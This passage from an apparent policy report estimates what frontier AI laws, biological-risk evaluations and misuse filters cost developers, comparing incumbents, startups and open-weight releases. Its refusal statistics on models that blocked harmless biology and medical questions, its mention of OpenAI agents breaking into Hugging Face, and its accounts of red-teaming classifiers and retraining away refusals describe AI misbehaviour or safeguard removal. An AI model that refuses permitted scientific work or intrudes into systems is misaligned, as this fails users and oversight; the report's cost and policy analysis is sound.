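The chatbots' first-year range for the RAISE bill is the best available basis for a rough calculation, because it concerns a frontier AI law and includes audits. The low end assumes California's official blended wage of $56.40 an hour, and the high end uses $250, the highest rate in the AB 1018 exercise:

- Low: 1,070 hours × $56.40 = about $60,000
- High: 2,810 hours × $250 = about $700,000

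The table applies these two bills to three invented firms. At the rental prices worked out earlier, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $110 million and one of 10^25 costs about $11 million.

| Firm | Revenue | Training run | Low bill, share of revenue / training | High bill, share of revenue / training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just over the American thresholds | $500 million | $110 million | 0.012% / 0.05% | 0.14% / 0.6% |
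| A hundred times larger | $50 billion | $11 billion | 0.00012% / 0.0005% | 0.0014% / 0.006% |
| Small, just over the EU threshold | $5 million | $11 million | 1.2% / 0.5% | 14% / 6% |

The smaller American firm pays a hundred times as large a share of its revenue as the giant does, as expected when costs are fixed. In practice the gap would be narrower, since a giant releases more models and writes more reports. Even so, 0.14% of revenue is unlikely to decide whether a company enters the market. An equal share of New York's costs would add another 0.07%. The high estimate of the smaller firm's bill would have to be about seven times larger to reach 1% of its revenue.

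The European firm is the case that fits the moat argument. Spending $700,000 on paperwork would cost it as much as several engineers, and it might have to pay from its first model. The table may overstate this burden, because the Code of Practice allows small firms simpler procedures and the estimated hours come from an American bill with audits. The European Commission's 2021 cost assessment of the AI Act doesn't cover the duties on general-purpose models, which lawmakers added later.

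In the United States, a startup that passes 10^26 FLOP while earning less than $500 million has far less to write than a developer earning more. Under New York's final text, its release report has seven items, and a system card (the document that developers usually publish with a new model) can serve as the report if it contains them. An incident report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and whether internal use was involved. Keeping somebody available to investigate a serious incident and file within 72 hours is harder, and demands more of a company of twenty people than of one of five thousand.

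### What developers have shown since January 2026

The leading labs were writing most of these documents before the law required them. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. The framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, and sabotage or loss of control by AI systems. Anthropic says much of it came from practices the company had followed for years, and it has had a voluntary policy on extreme risks since 2023. Anthropic gives no figure for the hours or money this took.

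Supporters of SB 53 made the same point before it passed, in a letter quoted in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) that called the requirements minimal compared with what companies already did voluntarily. If so, the law adds little to an incumbent's costs, because the incumbent would have worked most of the chatbots' hours anyway. A newcomer that has never written a safety framework would bear the full cost, though copying the structure of incumbents' published frameworks should save it a good part of the first year's work.

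A second state law doesn't require a full second set of documents. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that, because New York aligned its law with California's, developers don't yet face the substantial extra burden that supporters of federal preemption predicted. Anthropic plans to use one framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, which fits that view. But the two states still have different deadlines for reporting incidents, and both expect large developers to submit summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Each further state with its own variations would add some work, and more of that work would require a lawyer.

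Company accounts probably won't show paperwork costs, because a few hundred thousand dollars is too little for a large developer to report separately. Starting in January 2027, California's emergency office must publish a yearly anonymised summary of incident reports. The summaries should roughly show how often developers file, but not how long each report took.

None of these estimates or documents separates the biological duties from the rest. The Commerce survey would have covered biological weapons alongside hacking, influence operations and self-replicating models, and the state laws group weapons with cyberattacks and loss of control. If biology took up a third of the work, the high estimate of its cost would be about $230,000 a year. Adding biology to a framework that already covers the other risks would probably cost less, since the same lawyers, review process and publication can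 serve for all of them.

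## What biological evaluations and safeguards cost to run

A startup could test a model for biological and chemical dangers and run a basic filter on it for about half a million dollars a year. Copying the most demanding practices of the leading labs, including a laboratory trial, would cost it more than $5 million. Both totals depend on the assumptions set out below, but the inputs are better than the hour estimates for paperwork because several are published amounts that somebody actually spent.

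### Question sets and expert testers

The cheapest evaluation is a list of questions with known answers. One engineer can run thousands of them on a model within days, for little more than the cost of computing. Writing good questions is the expensive part. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions for virologists, cost $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, a broader set on biology research, cost $2.9 million.

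Developers also want to compare models with human experts. For *ABC-Bench* (2026), between 9 and 13 experts attempted each of three computer-based biology tasks, spending 175 hours in total. At an assumed $150 an hour, their time would cost about $26,000. Every model in the comparison beat the median expert.

Results like that make the cheap tests less useful. A model that does badly on them probably can't help an attacker much, so its developer can stop there. A high score doesn't show whether the model could help an attacker, so the developer of a model that beats the experts has to pay for a better test. The cost of evaluation therefore depends on the model's capability as well as the developer's budget. Several open models were already near expert scores in August 2025, so few serious newcomers can expect to need only the cheap tests.

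These prices are for biology. Published work on chemical weapons deals mostly with filters and uses cheaper grading methods. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tested a chemical-weapons filter by automatically comparing answers with checklists that a language model had written. No chemist has to grade each answer, but the checklists may contain the model's mistakes.

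The main cost of red-teaming is experts' time. To test an early version of its filters, Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a complete success. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% range from 3,242 to 7,417. At $150 an hour, that time would cost about $700,000. Anthropic probably paid much less, because it tied the payments to success and nobody fully succeeded.

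Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that testers spent 1,700 hours on a later version. That is about a month's work for ten people and would cost $255,000 at the same assumed rate. Both exercises tested the filters, but a developer also needs experts to test the model's knowledge without them.

### Studies of people, on paper and at the bench

A more direct way to measure uplift is to give one group of volunteers the model and another only the internet, set them the same problem, and have experts grade the results. Most public studies of this kind assess only written plans, and need a few dozen volunteers and several weeks. Developers rarely publish the cost of these studies. Suppose 60 volunteers work for 16 hours each at $100 an hour, and two staff members, at $20,000 a month each, spend three months designing the study and organising the grading. The total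 would be $216,000.

Written plans leave out the manual skill that laboratory work demands, so testing that skill means putting beginners in a real laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot in which Los Alamos National Laboratory recruited employees with no laboratory experience for a routine procedure with bacteria. According to the paper, such studies are hard to do well and can take months to plan and run.

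Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' safety filters, and 76 to use only the internet. The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus, using harmless stand-ins.

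The main measure was whether a person finished the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the data are consistent with a success rate anywhere from a quarter to 2.6 times that of people without models, so they don't show that the models were useless. People with models did better at growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. After seeing how rare success was, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range for that estimate is 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest handicap and a large benefit.

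The trial was too small to answer its question reliably because the researchers had expected beginners to do better. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before the results came out. The forecasts that Hong and colleagues cite, 12% and 27%, were also far too high.

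The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group, with the trial's own settings (a one-sided test, a 5% false-positive rate and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect), is

n = [1.645 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 1.282 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model, and p̄ is their average. The planned rates give 75 people per group, which is what the trial recruited. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, the formula gives about 350 per group, or 700 people in all.

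METR puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. If costs grew in proportion, a trial with 700 people would cost $8.7 million. Assuming half of the $1.9 million was one-time set-up, the larger trial would cost $5.3 million. Letting beginners work for longer might be cheaper, since more would finish and a smaller trial could then detect a difference. Either kind of trial would still cost far more than most startups could pay alone.

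Developers may not have to pay for a whole trial alone. The Frontier Model Forum, which the large labs founded, helped fund the trial along with two charities. METR points out that most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model for the participants to use is straightforward. Ten developers sharing a $1.9 million trial equally would pay $190,000 each.

### The price of a filter

The chemical-weapons filter that Sharma and colleagues tested added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Anthropic then tried a filter that reads the question and the answer together, which caught misuse better but added about 50%.

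The next version split the work in two. A check that takes very little compute, because it reuses calculations the model has already made, screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the more compute-intensive filter. If the check adds almost no compute and the filter adds 50%, sending one exchange in fifty to the filter adds about 1% overall. Anthropic reports an overhead of roughly 1% for the finished system. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the peer-reviewed paper on it, reports a 40-fold reduction from the 50% design, or 1.25%, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure.

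Other labs have found similar savings. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI chips, reports that OpenAI uses small, fast filters to choose what a slower model examines. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google's probes, which read a model's internal calculations, beat language-model filters at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and did better still when they passed about 8% of cases to a larger model. Google's comparison isn't specific to biology. A startup that trains its own model can copy these designs because it has access to those calculations.

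The 1% figure is for Claude Opus 4.0, a large and expensive model. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the filters come close to 5% of the total cost of serving some Anthropic models. This is probably because a filter of a given size adds proportionally more to the cost of serving a small, cheap model, the kind a startup is most likely to sell. Neither figure includes the cost of engineering labor, and METR thinks the recent filters probably took teams of software engineers months to build.

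Amodei also worries that companies will be tempted to drop their filters to save money, and he gives this as a reason for government action. This is a fair point about safety, but it also fits the theory of raising rivals' costs. Suppose the leader already filters, its smaller rivals don't, and a law requires them to start, adding 5% to their cost per request. In the theory section's invented market, the leader could raise its price by 44% of any increase in its rivals' costs. Here that would be about 2% of their cost per request, and the leader would have no new costs of its own. An exemption for small firms would remove this gain.

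### Blocked customers

Published error rates for filters are averages over all traffic, so they can understate how often filters refuse harmless scientific questions. The chemical-weapons filter raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points across all of Claude's ordinary traffic. Its successor refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of that traffic has nothing to do with biology or chemistry. Assuming that 1% of it does, and that the filter makes mistakes only there, the 0.05% rate would mean wrongly refusing one in twenty harmless scientific questions, which a startup selling to biologists would notice.

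Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because a narrower filter would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested the model that summer on ordinary medical and biological questions. It refused 17.4% of the American medical licensing questions and 99.4% of the questions asking for a rare disease diagnosis. Three other models refused no more than 0.4% on any of the text tests. Anthropic's own figure was under 5% of sessions, which could also be correct, since most sessions aren't about medicine.

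Anthropic spent several weeks on its August update, rewriting rules, consulting experts and retraining the filter. If the update's 85% cut in biology blocks applied evenly, refusals on the licensing questions would have dropped to about 2.6%. Even so, Anthropic acknowledges that the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

A large lab can make refusals less damaging by sending blocked questions to an older model, but a startup with only one model can't. Anthropic's fallback didn't always work. Okonkwo and colleagues logged 1,945 refusals through the developer API and found no sign that another model had answered any of them.

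Independent tests also find large differences between models from the same company. In *BioFirewall* (2026), which asked models to screen genetic sequences, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none of the harmless ones, Claude Opus 4.8 declined 6.6% and Claude Sonnet 5 declined 37.6%. Error rates can be lower on a broader set of questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says Beam handled 97.2% of 144 harmless biology prompts correctly, which means it refused about four, while the other models scored 97.7% to 100%. But Beam also refused only 64.6% of the high-risk requests, the second-best result among 13 models. A developer can reduce wrongful refusals by making a model refuse less of everything, so judging a model requires both rates.

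Developers' own numbers are most useful for comparing two versions of the same system. They are also the only source for computing overhead, which outsiders can't measure. They can't be used to compare companies, because each chooses its own traffic and definition of harmless, and uses its own model as the baseline. *RefusalBench* (2026), which covers 19 models, notes that developers compete on claims of fewer wrongful refusals in science with no shared evidence to support them. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* adds that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work. Developers also have a motive to skew the figures, since a lab that wants a filtering rule gains if the costs look low, and one that opposes the rule gains if they look high.

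### Reviewers and customer checks

Filters need staff to review what they flag, answer complaints and deal with reports of new ways to bypass them. After the US government forced Fable 5 offline in June 2026 over a way to bypass its cybersecurity filters, Anthropic announced a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also says that in the month before launch the company doubled the number of people working on those safeguards by moving staff from other teams, which a startup of thirty people could not do.

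Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which requires at least four full-time people, and closer to five once holidays are included. At an assumed $150,000 each, five people cost $750,000 a year. That cost is fixed until there are too many reports for one person at a time to handle, and then it grows with use.

Anthropic hasn't published what it costs to vet professionals for its Life Sciences Verification Program, which loosens the biology filters for those who pass. A few hundred dollars per organisation seems a reasonable guess, since banks and DNA synthesis companies do similar vetting.

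### A low and a high package

Suppose Heron, the imaginary startup, has revenue of $50 million, spends 40% of it on computing, releases one new model a year and has 500 biology customers to check. An engineer costs $20,000 a month, an outside expert $150 an hour and a reviewer $150,000 a year. These figures are all assumptions, but the trial's cost, the price of a virology test, the 1,700 hours and the filter percentages come from the sources above.

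| Item | Fixed or variable | Low package | High package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Fixed, per model | $40,000 (public tests, two months of an engineer) | $440,000 (the same, plus a private test priced like the virology one) |
| Expert testers | Fixed, per model | $30,000 (200 hours) | $255,000 (1,700 hours) |
| Study of people on paper | Fixed | None | $216,000 |
| Laboratory trial | Fixed | None | $1.9 million |
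| Building the filter | Fixed | $60,000 (three months of an engineer) | $480,000 (four engineers for six months) |
| Review staff | Fixed at first, then grows with use | $75,000 (half a person) | $750,000 (round the clock) |
| Running the filter | Variable | $200,000 (1% of computing) | $1 million (5%) |
| Customer checks | Variable | $50,000 ($100 each) | $250,000 ($500 each) |
| **Total** | | **$455,000, of which $205,000 fixed** | **$5.3 million, of which $4.0 million fixed** |

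The low package would cost 0.9% of Heron's revenue and the high package 10.6%. Neither figure includes the cost of lost customers or delay. The low package assumes that Heron adapts someone else's published filter, such as *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open-weight filter whose categories include chemical and biological weapons. If Heron had to run a filter as computationally demanding as the 2025 chemical-weapons filter, at 23.7% of its computing, the high package would rise to about 9 million.

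The evaluations in the high package cost 2.8 million in total. This report's earlier examples assumed 5 million for evaluations, which is therefore more than a developer is likely to spend on its own, unless a law required a trial large enough to give a clear answer.

For a company with revenue of 50 billion, the same 4 million in fixed costs is 0.008% of revenue, while running the filter costs between 200 million and a billion. Fixed costs make up about three quarters of Heron's high package but a tiny part of the larger company's. Only the high package costs enough to threaten a firm of Heron's size, and the American state laws would require neither package from it. A European startup with revenue of 5 million and a tenth as many customers as Heron would pay 4.6% of its revenue for the low package and 83% for the high one. Its actual cost would depend largely on what European officials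 count as an adequate evaluation.

In *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, Provos (2026) argues that Anthropic already pays for safety teams, evaluators and lawyers, so a law that requires them would turn its overhead into an advantage. He gives no cost figures, but the packages support part of his argument. A newcomer would pay a few hundred thousand dollars if the law accepted the low package and several million if it required the high one. He also objects that a spending threshold can catch a lab before it has any revenue, but $5 million is only 0.5% of a $1 billion annual research budget.

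### What money may not buy

In its account of the laboratory trial, METR says the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of talent, especially people who can run a complicated operation. Four people worked on the trial for over a year. They needed approval from an ethics board, a laboratory equipped for moderate biological risks, and advisers on biosecurity, virology and national security, who had to authorise publication. Even with the $1.9 million, a startup could spend a year finding people to run a trial.

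Weapons experts are harder to hire than biology experts. Many of the people who know chemical or biological weapons well have worked for governments, and some of what they know is classified. In the United States, a government agency has to grant a security clearance, and it does so only for work that requires access to classified information. A large lab with government contracts can work with cleared experts, but a startup may have no way to do so.

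Newcomers may also lack access to the test material. A question set that probes the most dangerous steps is itself dangerous to publish, so its makers keep it private or share it with organisations they trust. Sharma and colleagues also left out some details of their filters to keep them secure, so a newcomer can copy the general design but has to work out the rest.

Time is a problem for every developer, because labs usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. METR therefore suggests running trials perhaps twice a year, separately from launches, to check whether the quick tests can be trusted. This would suit small firms, which could share the cost and wouldn't have to delay a release. But METR limits the proposal to releases that a developer can largely reverse, for example by tightening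 the filters on a closed model after a bad result.

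## Open-weight developers and safeguards that users can remove

As Heron's case showed, an open-weight developer can't filter or monitor a model that people have already downloaded, so it couldn't meet a duty to keep safeguards running, however much it spent. A startup that sells access could meet that duty for a few million dollars at most.

Such a duty would also affect rich companies, including OpenAI, which released the open-weight gpt-oss models. It would protect companies that sell access to their models from competition with companies that give models away, whatever their size.

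### What each duty does to open release

| Duty | Can an open-weight developer meet it? | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Publish an assessment | Yes, at about the same cost as a closed lab | California, New York and Illinois laws |
| Keep filters and monitoring running | No, except on its own servers | Closed labs' current practice; no American state law requires it |
| Show that safeguards survive modification | Unsettled, since no test covers every modification | EU Code of Practice, which asks for safeguards that hold up against hostile retraining |
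| Take responsibility for later versions | Only in part, and with no limit on the cost | FRONTIER Act emergency orders, which extend to versions other people make |

The American state laws mostly fall in the first row. A developer could comply by publishing its framework and stating in its release report that users can remove the model's refusals.

Lawmakers could make a filtering duty workable by placing it on hosts, the companies that run open models on their own servers and sell access to them. A host sees every request and holds the weights, so it could run the cheap filters that closed labs use. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), a law and economics commentary, favours this approach because firms that provide access are often best placed to deal with misuse. But a duty on hosts wouldn't affect anyone who runs the model privately, which a careful attacker would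 probably do. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the largest models need specialised hardware, though some can run on a personal device.

Responsibility for later versions is hard to budget for because a developer can't predict how many people will modify its model or what they will do with it. If the Commerce Secretary suspended an open model under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could take down its own copies but not anyone else's.

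### Leaving the dangerous material out

Developers add most safeguards after a model's main training. These safeguards teach the model to refuse, but the hazardous knowledge stays in the weights, and users can regain access to it with a modest amount of retraining. Developers can instead remove hazardous material from the data before training, so that the model never learns it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch that differed only in their data and safeguards. They used a keyword list to flag documents that might contain risky biology. In the strict version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and let the harmless ones back in. They evaluated the models with questions about biology that is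 related to weapons but not itself dangerous.

The filtered models did much worse on those questions and showed no noticeable loss on unrelated subjects. They withstood more than ten times as much hostile retraining as models with the best earlier safeguards. Ordinary retraining on harmless text, which quickly wore down the earlier safeguards, didn't restore the missing knowledge.

The filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training did. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost less than $6,000 at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. At the same share, filtering the data for an $11 million training run would cost about $90,000. The real figure would probably be lower, because the cost of filtering grows with the amount of text, not the size of the model. An open developer pays this once per training run, however many people download the model.

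The method has limits that matter for a legal duty. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were weaker than other open models of their size, so the result may not hold for a large model that can work out what its training data left out. The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool, although this may add little uplift because a person could use the same tool without the model. No defence held against every combination of attacks. O'Brien and colleagues also note that tests like theirs can only show the least an attacker could achieve. A developer can therefore show only that its model withstood the attacks tested, so a law would have to state how much testing is enough.

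Filtering also puts open developers at a commercial disadvantage. A model that knows little virology is less useful to a vaccine researcher, and an open developer can't restore that knowledge for customers it has checked, as a closed lab could.

### Testing for the worst case

Users can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so developers learn little about what an attacker could do with it by testing only the released version. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained gpt-oss before its release. They assumed a skilled attacker who had a computing budget in the millions of dollars but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, gave it a web browser and trained it on specialist biology data.

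The retrained model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of the company's four biology tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI had judged o3 below its High level. In separate tests by SecureBio, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser. It fell well short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

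Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, and that teaching gpt-oss the material OpenAI had filtered out might have raised its scores further. They didn't retrain the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overstated how much gpt-oss added.

Their paper also has a result that somewhat weakens the case for data filtering. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half when it trained gpt-oss, yet the model's biology scores were about what one would expect from its general ability. This suggests that a light filter achieves little, but it doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues, who removed nearly everything their filter caught. OpenAI's test was also less controlled, because it compared gpt-oss with a different model, o4-mini. O'Brien and colleagues ran the cleaner experiment, but on small, weak models. OpenAI's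 was more realistic but used a weak filter, so regulators can't learn from either what a thorough filter would do to a frontier model.

A rule that required this kind of worst-case testing would make the ordinary moat argument apply again. A million dollars of computing is about 9% of the cost of a training run at the European threshold and 0.9% at the American one. OpenAI also used its own training system, which few startups could match. A less skilled tester would find less danger, which would make the model look safer.

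The 2025 findings are also becoming outdated, because the best closed models have outscored human experts on written biology tests and open models usually catch up within about a year. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach the High capability level if progress continued at the same pace.

### Little added risk, but no recall

Defenders of open release argue that one more model adds little to what an attacker can already get. OpenAI made this argument about gpt-oss. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most of the biology evaluations.

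Open models increase competition because any company with servers can offer them, which pushes prices down towards the cost of computing. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a November report by Republicans in Congress, which found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token (a word or part of a word) as Chinese ones. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on one from the Chinese startup Moonshot. Open models also help customers blocked by the filters on closed models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in July 2026, closed models refused to help Hugging Face's staff analyse the attack, so the staff used a Chinese open model.

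Opponents answer that nobody can undo an open-weight release. Amodei argues that the developer of an open model can't revoke access or update its safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). This matters most when the tests missed something. If a closed lab learns after release that its model gives more uplift than it thought, it can tighten the filter within days, but an open developer can only publish a warning. Axios adds that closed labs stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open models. Even so, Anthropic opposes a blanket ban on them, as does the chipmaker Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

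Comparing each release with the best existing open model can also let risk build up. Suppose a new open model appears every three months and scores four points higher than the last. Each release adds only four points, but the best model available to attackers improves by 16 points in a year. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend also looking at a model's absolute level of risk.

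DeepSeek adopted a policy in December 2026 that uses both standards. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, a Chinese news report, DeepSeek may publish the weights of any model weaker than the strongest open one. A model that matches or beats the strongest open one, but is below the global frontier, needs strict safeguards, explicit approval and tests with its guardrails off. If a model reaches the global frontier, DeepSeek will keep its weights private unless it can show a sufficient safety margin. DeepSeek can change its own policy, but the policy shows that an open developer considers such tests affordable.

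An article in Tech Policy Press argues that developers shouldn't be excused from adding safeguards just because users can remove them, since users can remove them from closed models too. It calls for a ban on models that fail a government review, but acknowledges the common view that such a ban is impossible to enforce. It quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that copies spread worldwide within minutes and that a ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers".

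### Proposals that keep release open

The EU AI Act's open-source exemption does not relieve developers of biological misuse duties, because those duties apply only to models with systemic risk, which the exemption does not cover. An open-weight developer whose training run costs 11 million dollars therefore has the same biological misuse duties as OpenAI.

Its licence conditions may also help Chinese developers more often than American ones. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or impose extra terms on companies with very large numbers of users. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) reports that 81% of Chinese models above 20 billion parameters carry one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones.

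The US government's voluntary review of new frontier models reportedly exempts American open-weight models (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). The exemption spares their developers any delay, but the government may not examine models that it cannot recall once they are released.

According to SmarterX, an AI education company, the AI startup Thinking Machines Lab proposes releasing a model in stages. It would first offer the model through a service it can monitor, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports doing so. Staging would catch some of the mistakes that make a release dangerous. But the developer would have to run a hosted service for months, with filters and review staff, and a university or small open-source group may not have the money or customers to do that.

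Leading labs want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes that any lab claiming this protection be required to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each has passed an independent risk evaluation. Startups could then plan their products around future releases, which they can't do while American open releases are voluntary and irregular.

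The proposal would help companies that build on other people's models more than those that train their own. An independent open developer would have to compete with free models from the richest labs, while those labs would be allowed to cooperate with one another. Max von Thun's worry about a "safety cartel" applies to this arrangement, although the required releases would limit how much such a group could charge. The evaluation would have to be strict enough to catch a dangerous model and lenient enough to pass one that can compete with Chinese models. The Manhattan Institute concedes that the range of standards that would do both may be narrow. That range could disappear as open models approach expert level in biology, at least for models trained on unfiltered data.

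### Do American rules push users towards Chinese models?

An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China and would send the world's users to Chinese models. Many already use them. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, Chinese open models handled 1.2% of tokens in late 2024, nearly 30% at peaks in 2025 and more than 45% by April 2026, according to the Manhattan Institute. These figures exclude people who run models on their own machines, and a service built for comparing models may attract price-conscious customers.

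Regulation can't explain most of this growth. The share had reached 30% before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the law requires little of open developers. The companies in the congressional report said they chose models for their performance, cost, speed and flexibility. The Manhattan Institute largely blames American labs for releasing open models so rarely. But the same figures show that customers switch easily, so if a rule made American open models scarcer or worse, those models would probably lose users quickly.

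A rule that binds only American open developers might also do little for safety. An attacker can download whichever open model is best, so restricting American models removes a danger only if they are better at biology than the Chinese ones. In August 2025 gpt-oss was slightly better on some tests. By 2026 most of the capable open models were Chinese, as Hedlin notes, which weakens the safety case for such a rule. A rule on hosts avoids part of this problem because it could cover any model that a company runs for American customers, wherever the developer is based.

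Congress is also considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, which would not raise any American developer's costs. The supply of Chinese models may shrink for other reasons. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was weighing export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open weights. American limits on overseas computing could also delay the next flagship models from Moonshot and its rival Zhipu, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). If the strongest Chinese models were no longer released as open weights, American restrictions on open release would improve safety more but also harm competition more, because neither attackers nor startups would have an equally good substitute.

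## Disclosure rules and approval before release: evidence from other industries and from AI

The oldest American law on frontier AI took effect only in January 2026, so nobody has yet measured how such laws affect competition. Economists have measured the effects of older rules in other industries. Europe's privacy law, which requires no prior approval, hurt small suppliers more than large ones, at least at first. Medical approval has also burdened small firms, and the wait can cost a newcomer more than the paperwork. The AI laws now in force resemble the privacy law, while the federal proposals that critics attack would move partway towards an approval system like medicine's.

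### What Europe's privacy law did to small suppliers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data. A website owner needs no licence to operate but risks a heavy fine for breaking the rules. Most websites load tools from outside vendors, such as those that show advertisements or count visitors, and each vendor that handles personal data adds to the owner's legal risk.

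In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg recorded which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the law took effect. Within a week, sites had cut the average number of vendors they used for EU visitors by 15%, from 14.4 to 12.4. The number of advertising vendors fell by about a quarter, and the only category that grew was privacy compliance software. Sites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration among vendors rose by 17%.

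Their concentration index adds up the squares of the vendors' market shares, so it rises when business shifts to the largest vendor. Suppose three vendors serve 50, 30 and 20 sites. Their shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, and the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. If a new law leaves them with 47, 24 and 14 sites, total use falls by 15% and the leader loses three sites, but its share rises to about 55% and the index to about 4,126.

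AdExchanger's *Privacy regs like GDPR hurt competition in the short term, study finds* reports that Google's analytics tool won 93.5% of the time when it competed head to head with another vendor for a place on a site. Yet both Google and Facebook reached fewer sites than before GDPR. A rule can therefore strengthen a large firm against its rivals while making it worse off.

Johnson and colleagues attribute the concentration to websites' choice of vendors, not to visitors' answers to consent requests. Website owners chose vendors they had heard of because those vendors seemed safer. AI laws mostly don't create this incentive because they place the duties on the developer. A hospital that buys access to a model, for example, isn't responsible for the developer's biology tests. The incentive could arise if a law made customers share that responsibility. The study's headline figures also cover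 only one week, which is too short to show a lasting advantage.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) covers 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left after GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. The paper also estimates a model of how users choose apps and how developers decide to enter. In that model, GDPR reduces the benefit users get from apps by about a third in the long run.

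This is the strongest evidence that a rule can keep newcomers out even if it doesn't require approval. But an app can be a one-person side project that earns a few hundred dollars, so even a small legal cost can exceed what the developer expects to make. For a frontier model, even the high estimate of the paperwork cost is under 1% of the training cost. GDPR also applies to one-person developers, whereas the American state laws cover almost no small AI firms. The app study is more relevant to the EU's AI rules than to the state laws, especially if officials ever applied the heavier duties to cheap models.

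### Who pays most to comply

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, by Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic, measures the share of the wage bill that American employers spend on complying with regulation of all kinds. It combines records of the occupations at individual workplaces from 2002 to 2014 with descriptions of the tasks each occupation involves. The share averaged 1.34%. It rose with workplace size up to around 500 employees, then fell.

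The hump differs from the steady decline we would expect if regulation cost the smallest firms most, as is usually claimed. A likely reason is that many American rules exempt small employers, and officials have less reason to inspect them, so the heaviest burden falls on firms that have outgrown the exemptions but can't yet spread the cost widely. The invented firms in the theory section showed the same pattern once the small one was exempt.

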